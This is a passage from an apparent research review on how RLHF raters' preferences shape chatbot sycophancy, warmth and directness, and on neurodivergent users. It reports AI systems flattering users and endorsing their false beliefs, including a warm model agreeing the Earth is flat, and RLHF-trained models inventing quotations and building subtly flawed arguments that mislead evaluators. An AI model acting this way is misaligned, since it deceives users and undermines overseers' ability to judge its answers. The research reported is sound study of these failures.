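Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta point out that agreeing with the user is often correct, as when the user says that Paris is the capital of France. They therefore used a language model to grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. In tests, its grades matched human experts' grades about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

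| Dataset | All claims | True factual claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters rewarded agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena voters did the reverse. They judge replies to their own messages, so they may be reacting to being told they are right. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF only imagined they had written the message, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the voters' role may not be the cause.

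People who like an agreeable answer may also misjudge the model behind it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality. In some of this research, participants also trusted sycophantic models more than other models and considered them less biased. Enjoying agreement is a matter of taste, but thinking a model is impartial because it agrees with you is a misreading that favours agreeable models.

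### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model on raters' preferences affects their judgement of its answers. The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and they earned more when they were right. They judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which.

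RLHF with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes raised the share of answers that people accepted by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people's acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a second reward model, trained on judgements of similar arguments, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

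The trained models selected or invented supporting quotations and built consistent arguments with subtle gaps, but they had not become friendlier. In a parallel experiment on programming, students also accepted 18.3 percentage points more wrong programs after the model was trained, even though they had ten minutes for each and could run the code. The reward in that experiment depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which the researchers had chosen to imitate the way students checked programs, so nobody's preference for a particular tone affected it.

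Wen and colleagues used small models (7 billion parameters) and strict time limits. Their result is still some of the best evidence for the shortcut account, because they asked evaluators about correctness instead of preference and paid them to judge it accurately. The evaluators misjudged the answers because they didn't have enough time to check them properly.

### How a small bias grows

A preference that shifts a few votes in a hundred can have a much larger effect on the finished model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard result about training with the penalty described earlier, which keeps the model close to its starting point. For two kinds of answer, the result implies that

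new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 53 times out of 100. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a reward gap of 0.12. If the model initially agrees half the time, the odds of agreement are 1 to 1. With a β of 0.1, training raises them to 3.3 to 1, so the model agrees 77% of the time. With a β of 0.05, the odds become 11 to 1 and the model agrees 92% of the time.

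Training can amplify a small preference without the raters becoming more biased. The raters choose the higher-scoring answer 53 times in 100, but a model trained under a weak penalty can give it almost every time. The formula describes training that runs to completion, and engineers often stop earlier. It also applies to good qualities, so training would amplify a small preference for truthfulness in the same way.

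Reward models can distort raters' preferences. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, the added features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The model was trained on data in which answers with jargon won slightly more often than not, perhaps because better answers happened to contain more of it. It then favoured jargon even where it added nothing.

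The difference is even larger for expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model trained on the datasets they searched. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged openings −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means the plain version should win 99.7% of the time, whereas raters had chosen hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The test used openings with no answer attached, so the gap would probably be smaller for complete answers.

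Sharma and colleagues examined the model that Anthropic used to score answers when training Claude 2. Given a user's misconception, it scored a convincing sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. The bare correction resembles a direct answer, but its low scores may not reflect a penalty for directness alone, because it also gave the user less information and the researchers had picked the sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 drafts. They did not ask people to judge the bare corrections.

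Training against this scoring model increased only some kinds of sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, though it had shown some sycophancy before this stage. When the researchers instead used the scoring model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, some forms of sycophancy declined, perhaps because the scoring model also gave truthful answers higher scores.

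### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a company rewarding agreement by accident is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

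OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and users in a limited test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

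OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the estimate of how much the thumbs-up data contributed is the company's own. The data also came from users reacting to replies in their own conversations, not from paid raters. These users are more like the Arena voters, who rewarded agreement most when somebody was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

A sycophantic answer doesn't always indicate that raters rewarded sycophancy. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, as well as feedback, might make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested a related effect in 14 models. Placing a description of the user directly before the question raised the rate of unjustified agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any further training.

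### Remedies and what they displace

Developers have tried to correct reward models for these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues took rejected answers, had GPT-4o add padding, jargon or another unwanted feature, and trained the reward model to score them below the chosen answers. Disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. But the training overcorrected for lists and sycophancy, which the original models had not favoured more than people did, and disagreement on those two features rose slightly.

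*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) finds the direction in a reward model's internal calculations that corresponds to a feature such as length or confidence, then reduces its influence on the final score without retraining the model. One test uses pairs from the Arena in which style favors the response the voter rejected. Five unedited reward models agreed with the voter in 20% to 51% of these pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. Editing raised the average from about 33% to 51%. The researchers chose these pairs because they were difficult, so the low scores don't describe ordinary performance, but they do show that people sometimes choose against style when a reward model does not.

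Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers, varying the random seed and the strength of the penalty. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

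One likely reason is that a model can shorten an answer by leaving out hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and reward models tend to score the result as more confident. The same researchers also studied 14,375 replies from eight models to people on a Reddit forum who had described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that they were. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a penalty on length could favour agreement too. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

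Developers can easily miss such a shift because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. The chat model then writes new answers, which may exploit a feature that hardly varied in the fixed set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed set can reliably distinguish a real correction from a displaced bias, even if the tester knows exactly how good every answer is. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough evidence to rule out displacement. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together in the answers a model writes after training.

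Liu and colleagues trained chat models with an edited reward model and had another AI judge the results. Verbosity and sycophancy fell while quality stayed about the same. Confidence would still need the same check, because it rose under the length penalty.

A company that wanted to protect direct answers could therefore fail if it penalised only length. In the student survey example, a length penalty might remove the greeting, the advice or a warning about uncertainty. Only removing the greeting would make the answer more direct without making it worse.

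### Whether any of these biases is neurotypical

None of these studies compared autistic with non-autistic raters, so they can only show whether raters' preferences look like neurotypical norms.

A preference for length or lists does not fit neurotypical norms of communication. Neither helps to soften criticism or show feeling, and a list can make an answer more explicit. A preference for confidence fits even less well, because people often hedge out of politeness in ordinary conversation, as in "I might be wrong, but". If raters expected the same courtesy from an AI, they should tolerate hedged answers more, but they mark them down. The comparison is imperfect, because doubt about a fact differs from tact about someone's work. However, the politeness markers that Oprea and Bâra counted are among the clearest examples of neurotypical norms, and they had almost no correlation with raters'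 choices.

Agreement is a better candidate. Telling people plainly that they are wrong breaks a common rule of conversation, and the reward for agreeing with mistaken claims was largest when the claims were moral or interpersonal, where most people expect tact. But an autistic user may be just as pleased to hear that they are right. Agreement is also separate from the direct style. "Yes" is direct and agrees, while the warm answer about the survey tells the student not to make the claim.

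Raters' tastes also vary more than a single set of norms would suggest. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a method that finds the features that predict people's choices without a researcher listing them in advance. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported that five to ten features accounted for much of the predictable preference in each of six datasets. The 2026 paper found that Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while the annotators of the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets disfavor them. The norms account could accommodate this difference, since neurotypical people also joke in some settings and not in others, but it would have to specify which norm applies in each setting before anyone looks at the votes.

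Movva and colleagues used the same method to estimate how much weight each Community Alignment annotator gave to certain features, which improved predictions of the annotators' choices. If a similar project also asked annotators about their neurotype, researchers could compare how much weight autistic and non-autistic people give to agreement, hedging and politeness. If autistic annotators gave less weight to agreement, that would be the first direct evidence that the bias toward agreement is partly neurotypical.

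## What people infer about care and honesty from an AI's tone

Raters' votes don't record what they believe about a model, such as whether it cares about the user or is likely to be right. Psychologists have asked about some of these beliefs directly, mostly by having people judge written replies to someone describing a good or bad experience.

### How caring the words seem

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 556 participants. Participants read descriptions of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person, and rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. The AI's replies averaged 4.08 and the volunteers' 3.47, and the AI's lead was larger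 for bad experiences than for good ones.

The volunteers had trained to support callers by phone, so writing a single message to a stranger was not their usual work. Raters also judged the reply rather than its author, rating whether it reflected the person's feelings, whether it was compassionate and whether it was impersonal. A rater can call a reply compassionate without believing that software feels compassion, just as people call a sympathy card kind. The scores therefore show that people notice warm wording, but not that they form a false belief about the AI.

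People who like an AI's sympathy don't necessarily seek it out. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a person or an AI would reply to them in each of a series of situations. Across four experiments, they chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose them. In the first experiment, the AI's replies scored 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale.

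Part of that lead came from weak human replies, written by five research assistants who each wrote 40. When the researchers replaced these with better human replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead in empathy fell to 0.18 points. The lead was 0.26 points in the last experiment, in which 148 people described events from their own lives and most returned hours later to read replies written for them.

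Wenger and colleagues' participants came closer to misreading the AI when they rated how much effort the author had put into each reply. They gave the AI higher scores than the human writers in all four experiments, although they knew which was which. ChatGPT produces a long, attentive paragraph as easily as a short one, so anyone who took the wording as a sign of real exertion was wrong. But effort is an odd thing to ask about with software, and Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were human. If so, they were describing how much effort such a reply would take a person.

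### The same words from a different author

Compassion ratings also depend on who people think wrote the reply. In two of their experiments, Ovsyannikova and colleagues told about half of the participants which reply came from an AI. Participants who weren't told rated the AI's replies 0.83 points more compassionate than the crisis volunteers' and preferred them 74% of the time. Those who were told rated the AI's replies 0.38 points higher and preferred them 62% of the time.

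Other researchers have varied the label separately from the text. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a complicated situation of their own and received a reply from a person or an AI, under a label that was sometimes false. People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but also when the reply was labeled as human. When the labels were accurate, these effects roughly cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used only AI-generated replies in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants rated a reply as more empathetic when they thought a human had written it. According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply instead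 of an immediate one from an AI.

The words were the same under both labels, so the difference must come from what people believed about the author. Similarly, raters in Lim and colleagues' experiment judged a film of an honest speaker differently after hearing that the speaker was autistic. Rating a reply lower for empathy because software wrote it may be reasonable. If someone wants a reply from a person who feels for them, software may be unable to supply it, however good its wording is.

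The discount is harder to defend when the question is about accuracy. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which about 1,050 people read medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI or both. People who saw the AI label rated the advice as less empathetic and less reliable than those who saw the human label, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each case, but found it equally easy to understand. The advice was equally reliable whatever the label, so the groups could not all have been right, although it makes sense for readers who can't check medical advice to consider who wrote it.

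*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found the same kind of doubt among 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. But *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the label.

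Someone comparing two chatbot answers believes an AI wrote both. A general distrust of AI lowers both scores equally and cancels out, as a strict rater's severity does in the earlier equation for ratings. Distrust changes which answer the rater prefers only if it lowers the score of one style more than the other. People might accept a bare fact from an AI but find its sympathy hollow, which would favour the direct answer.

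The label can also work in the AI's favour. The reason bears on the weakest premise of the norms account, that raters interpret an AI's wording as they would a person's. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 199 American employees what they expected humans and AI systems to be capable of. On a seven-point scale, employees rated humans higher than AI systems both for judging people negatively (6.20 versus 3.76) and for empathy (6.41 versus 2.69).

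In the main experiments, participants imagined arriving late to work at a bookshop and heard a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about the encounter, then listened to the same message of support, which supposedly came from either a coworker or an AI. People who believed it came from an AI were less worried about what its author thought of them (3.00 compared with 3.45 out of 5) and less anxious (3.19 compared with 3.73). The result was similar when the human was a stranger at a support hotline.

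A rater who doesn't expect an AI to disapprove of anyone has less reason to hear disapproval in its bare "No". That weakens the norms account, in which misreading begins when a rater hears irritation or dismissal in plain words. But the message in these experiments was supportive, and a blunt one might have raised different expectations. Participants also rated an AI's capacity for negative judgement near the middle of the scale, so many did not rule it out. Raveendhran and Foulk ran the two bookshop experiments in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but people also feared judgement less from an AI in live conversations in 2023.

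### Whether a warm answer is more reliable

It would be reasonable to trust a warm answer more than a direct one if warm answers were usually more accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how training a model to be warmer affects its accuracy.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. The rewrites used more expressions of empathy, validating phrases, informal wording and words such as "we". The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging in size from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

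Each model answered questions with known answers on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, before and after the training. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the model and the subject. The warm versions had higher error rates in every subject, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points in general knowledge to 8.6 in medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points, so a model that originally answered 80 questions in 100 correctly would answer about 73 correctly after the training.

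For some questions, the researchers also added a sentence in which the user mentioned a feeling, described their relationship to the model or proposed a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in several of these conditions.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
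| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model answers that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model says it is sorry the user feels that way and agrees that the Earth is flat. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) adds an example in which the user expresses no sadness. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might begin by calling it "an interesting response".

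Retraining of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, which is close to the style the norms account concerns. The resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They were consistently more accurate than the warm versions, and the difference was significant in 79% of the conditions tested. The warm models also gave shorter answers than the originals (734 characters compared with 877), but almost all of their extra errors remained after adjusting for length. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so most had not become less capable in general.

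A rater who took these models' warmth as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong, as would one who doubted the direct versions because they sounded cold. But the experiment measured the models' errors, not people's trust in them, so it doesn't show that people make either mistake. Warmth could still be a fair sign of accuracy across different products, if companies that can afford to make a chatbot pleasant can also afford to make it accurate.

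The size of the effect depends on how developers produce the warmth. When Ibrahim and colleagues simply instructed three models to be warm, accuracy fell less, and less consistently. Commercial developers use more elaborate training, which might avoid the problem. The warm and direct training texts may also have differed in more than warmth, since agreeing with someone is one way to sound warm. The researchers suggest that models learn to link warmth with inaccuracy from human text, because people often soften the truth when they are being kind, or that raters reward warmth over correctness. Their experiment tested neither explanation.

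### Preferences for a less human tone

*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) found that warm answers won less often in five collections of preference data with more than 400,000 examples, including HH-RLHF and votes from Chatbot Arena. If raters took warmth as evidence of care or competence, warm answers should have won more often.

They measured how human an answer sounds with GPT-2, an early language model that assigns a probability to any piece of text. The score compares the probability of the answer after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said":

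score = log( P(answer after "He said" or "She said") / P(answer after "It said") )

One score for how human a text sounds uses GPT-2 to compare how likely the text is to come from a person or a thing. "Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it much more often than things do in the text GPT-2 learned from, while a piece of computer code gets a negative score. A similar score for warmth compares speakers such as a friend or mentor with speakers such as a stranger or examiner. The scores agreed reasonably well with human judgements, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of the warmth score to track their models' training.

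In all five datasets, the preferred answers sounded less human on average than the rejected ones. They were also less warm and more socially distant. The difference was largest in PRISM, which has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Its preferred answers had an average score of 0.04 and its rejected answers 0.08. These scores are log ratios, so the preferred answers were roughly 4% less human-like. For greetings, the preferred answers were about 3% more human-like, but that difference was not significant. People's race, gender, age and familiarity with language models did not explain their preferences. Cheng and colleagues did not compare neurotypes.

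These votes don't isolate tone, because the answers often came from models of very different ability. In one pair, a user asks how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected answer, from an early Llama model, begins with a cheerful offer to help, while the preferred one, from an early Claude model, begins by listing methods. A voter could have chosen the second for its content, regardless of tone. The scores also covered only the first 300 characters of each answer, where greetings and offers of help usually appear.

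Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model to sound less human and asked people to compare its answers with the original model's. People preferred the less human version for 40% of 500 prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that wasn't significant. This is a better test than the voting data, and it suggests that people had no strong preference. Both results would be hard to explain if people generally penalized the direct style, but this comparison didn't hold content fixed either. Annotators found the less human answers more informative as well as less wordy.

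Their comments show that warmth can count against an AI. Some people chose the original model because it was friendly and engaging, but others found it too friendly. One objected that an AI doesn't feel things, writing, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot that helps people rethink stressful events, reports the same split. One participant called the "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another found a message kind despite knowing it was automated. Both knew they were talking to software, so their disagreement was about taste.

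### The complaints about GPT-5

The most public dispute over a chatbot's tone began in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier* reports that it came across as "too formal, distant, and detached". In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that some people who had relied on the old model for advice about their lives lost it without warning.

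OpenAI reversed part of the change almost at once. In notes that Willison reprinted on 8 August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. About a week later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, while trying not to bring back the sycophancy that had led it to withdraw a GPT-4o update that April. In an announcement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI called the changes subtle and said that users had found the model too formal. Some users complained about the warmer version too, and the company said it was working towards letting people set the chatbot's style themselves.

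GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than tone, so the reaction to it doesn't prove that people want warmth. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025), users also complained that its answers were shorter, that it was slower and that they could send fewer messages. Some suspected OpenAI of cutting costs. On the first day, the component that chose which version of the model answered each question was broken for hours, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Someone who thought GPT-5 less able than GPT-4o that day may have correctly judged the answers they got, rather than been misled by their tone.

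The people who complained were also self-selected, and many were attached to a particular model. Their complaints are good evidence that some users value a warm tone enough to protest when they lose it, and the company's response shows that such feedback can change a model's manner within days. But the complaints don't measure how many users were content with the plainer style, since satisfied people seldom post about it.

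### When warmth helps the user

Little of this evidence shows tone misleading people. The clearest errors, about medical advice and headlines, came from changing the label on identical text. People might have given high scores for effort because they misread warm wording, but they may also have been answering a different question. The compassion scores, the votes for less human answers and the comments about friendliness are better evidence of what people like than of what they misread. The experiments on empathy could not show whether people misread tone, because they compared different texts or changed only the supposed author. None gave people the same advice in both a warm and a direct version.

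The best case for warmth is that users often want it. A person who describes a bereavement, for example, is often asking for comfort, so warmth is part of a useful answer, and a rater who prefers the warm reply may be judging it correctly. In Wenger and colleagues' last experiment, people felt more heard by an AI's replies about their own experiences than by replies from human strangers. Raveendhran and Foulk cite research by De Freitas and colleagues in which companion apps eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. People who have nobody to talk to when they need it could gain a good deal from this, even if they know that the software feels nothing.

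However, these benefits are mostly feelings that people reported soon after reading a reply, and researchers can't attribute all of them to warm wording because an AI's reply may also be longer, more attentive to detail or simply available. Raveendhran and Foulk's participants felt less anxious because they thought an AI was less likely to judge them, and a plainly worded reply might have had some of the same effect. The case for warm wording is also weaker when someone mainly needs a correct answer, as with the student's question about the survey.

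Sad users are the hardest case because they have the most to gain from a kind reply, and the warm-trained models made the most extra errors with them. A rater who judges only how comforting a reply is could reward a model for confirming a distressed person's mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that their warm models also wrongly sided with users who asked for personal advice. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. The warm answer about the survey is a simple example, because its "no" to the student is as clear as the one in the direct answer.

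## Whether today's AI systems sound neurotypical

If current models already write as the majority expects, raters rarely see the direct style and have little chance to misread it. The evidence seems mixed. Some neurodivergent users complain that chatbots sound too neurotypical, while some readers mistake autistic people's writing for a chatbot's. Both groups could be right if they are noticing different features.

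### Warm but literal, polite but over-explicit

A model can have one feature of the direct style, such as being literal, explicit, sparing with courtesies or undemonstrative, without having the others. For example, if the student with the survey asks, "Do you know how many people I need?", a model might answer warmly but literally, "Yes, I do, and I love that you're asking!" without giving the number.

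A polite but over-explicit answer might be, "If time allows, you may wish to survey more students. By students, I mean people enrolled at your university, and by more, I mean at least a hundred." Most people expect the courtesies but not the definitions, because people usually leave out what the listener already knows.

These features can also occur separately in people's writing. Serwis Naukowy UW, the University of Warsaw's science news site, describes a comparison of essays by autistic and neurotypical students. The autistic students' essays were generally shorter but used longer words. They had fewer positive words but about as many negative ones, and focused on facts and actions rather than characters' inner experiences. Teachers saw no significant difference in quality.

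Language models also use slightly longer words than people do, according to research by the statistician Alex Reinhart and colleagues, described in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*. A reader who noticed only the vocabulary might think a chatbot and an autistic student sound alike, although a chatbot with a cheerful tone uses many positive words.

### What users and designers say

The complaint that chatbots sound neurotypical rests on less evidence than later papers suggest. In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025) searched 61 Reddit communities for discussions of AI between November 2022 and January 2024. They found enough material in 27, covering autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, and analysed 1,653 posts, comments and replies. One person with ADHD called ChatGPT's answers "very neurotypical" and described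 many rounds of rewording to get something that matched their way of thinking.

The percentages in the Reddit study imply only about ten complaints of this kind, all from the autism and ADHD communities. The category also includes complaints that aren't about tone, such as an autistic user's frustration that ChatGPT avoided describing autism in negative terms, which is a complaint about the company's content rules. Yet *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) cites the study as showing that users frequently have this problem.

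In the autism communities, people discussed using AI to get their tone right about ten times as often as they complained about neurotypical bias. One said ChatGPT supplied the subtle rules of professional emails that "neurotypicals seem to just know". Another called it a "Human to Autist" translator. These users value ChatGPT because it has learned the majority's conventions, but people can value it for that and still complain about how it communicates.

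Some autistic users also find chatbots easier to talk to than people. One was relieved that ChatGPT did not misunderstand their direct questions, and praised its kindness in the same comment. Carik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which autistic adults preferred a language model's advice about communication at work to a human's, because it was always available and did not judge them. A chatbot can therefore sound warm in a neurotypical way and still handle direct questions well. Carik and colleagues paraphrased the comments to protect privacy, so the exact wording is not reliable evidence of what users meant by "neurotypical". The comments are also about models from 2022 to early 2024.

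*I Hadn't Thought About That* interviewed 16 designers in the United States who build robots, chatbots and other human-like systems. They associated machines with other features besides a flat tone. One considered text-only communication "overly robotic", and another replaced a numerical scale with words because numbers felt unnatural. Designing this way could make a system worse for someone who prefers text and exact quantities. Twelve of the 16 had not considered what neurodivergent users might need.

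The designers' most common aims were personalisation, which ten mentioned, and natural language, which seven did. Six wanted their systems to seem serious, which included a professional tone and not being overly positive, while only three mentioned compassion and three encouragement. With so few designers, the counts are only a rough guide. The interviews were about the designers' own projects, so they don't show what the makers of ChatGPT or Claude want.

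### Telling a model that the user is neurodivergent

Gupta and Buryi measured how Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the chat version of GPT-5 write by default and how they adapt to neurodivergent users. They used 24 prompts about planning tasks, technical concepts, distressing experiences and ways to act more "normal". Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile of a neurodivergent user, and with the profile plus instructions on how to adapt. The four profiles described a user with ADHD, an autistic user, a dyslexic user, and a user with both autism and ADHD. This produced 576 answers, which they call NDBench.

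| Measure | No background | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softeners per answer | about 2 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| Emojis per answer | almost none | about 1 | about 1 |
| Change in headings per answer | – | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Change in length (tokens) | – | +39 | +84 |
| Encouragement to mask, Claude (0–4) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Encouragement to mask, GPT-5 (0–4) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

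Softeners are words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "might" and "could". The default answers also scored higher for cheerfulness than the answers the models gave after receiving a profile. On the automatic measure used, which runs from −1 to 1, GPT-5's default answers averaged 0.90 and Claude's averaged 0.49. Long answers can get extreme scores because they contain more emotional words, but the answers to neurodivergent users were longer, so length doesn't explain their lower scores.

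By default, these models wrote more softly and cheerfully than they did for the users in the profiles. This fits the complaint that their ordinary manner is neurotypical, but a short description was enough to change it. The effect of the word "autistic" is unclear because the profiles also listed preferences for tone, format and detail. A neurotypical user who asked for the same things might have got the same answers.

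Besides being more direct, the adapted answers had more emojis, and two AI judges scored them higher for validating the user's experience, which one of the instructions had requested. With the profile and instructions, GPT-5's validation score rose from 1.70 to 3.31 out of 4. Using fewer softeners could also remove useful information, because "might" can express real doubt as well as politeness.

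The masking scores measure what the models advised, not how they sounded. In one prompt, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. By default, both models gave practical advice on how to behave like neurotypical people in meetings. With the instructions, which told them not to recommend masking, they said the aim was to work out what the boss meant. The profile alone barely changed the masking scores.

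The default scores were low, though, at less than 1 out of 4. An explanation of how to fit in also answers the question the user asked. Gupta and Buryi did not ask neurodivergent people which answers they preferred. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for some results, including GPT-5's masking score with instructions, which appears as both 0.50 and 0.40.

The evidence about users and models suggests that current chatbots follow some neurotypical norms but not others. They express feeling, soften some statements and can explain what people leave unsaid. But a reply divided into headings and numbered steps spells out far more than most people would in conversation. An autistic user might dislike a chatbot's cheerfulness but appreciate its numbered steps.

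### Autistic writing and an old AI detector

If chatbots sound neurotypical, it is odd that anyone would mistake autistic people's writing for theirs. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested whether software makes this mistake. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts from 13 communities for autistic people and 12 general communities where people tell similar personal stories. They ran the posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model.

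The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism communities as AI-generated and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for length and several other features, Chambers and Kelley found that posts from the autism communities had 25% higher odds of being flagged. Because shorter posts were more likely to be flagged and posts in the autism communities were shorter on average, the researchers repeated the test using exactly 300 words from each of 33,216 posts. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the adjusted odds were 50% higher for the autism communities, so length did not explain the difference.

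Perplexity and burstiness did not explain the difference either. Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word, and burstiness here means how much sentence length varies. AI-generated text tends to score low on both, but posts from the autism communities scored about the same as the others, or slightly higher. The detector gives only a probability, so it is unclear what caused the difference.

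The detector's age seriously limits what the result can show about whether chatbots sound autistic. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to continue text and did not use raters' preferences to make it a chat assistant, so a post that resembles GPT-2's output may not resemble an answer from ChatGPT. The result still matters to people whose teachers or employers use such software. Another free detector that Chambers and Kelley tried gave the same scores to two decimal places, which suggests that it was running the old model.

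The researchers also had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. Some members of the autism communities are not autistic, and some autistic people post elsewhere. Chambers and Kelley suspect these errors hid a larger difference between the groups. Random errors would shrink the measured difference, but the communities also discuss different subjects, so the detector may have reacted to the subject rather than to anything autistic about the writing. The detector classed more than 98% of the posts in each group as human.

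### People who suspect a machine
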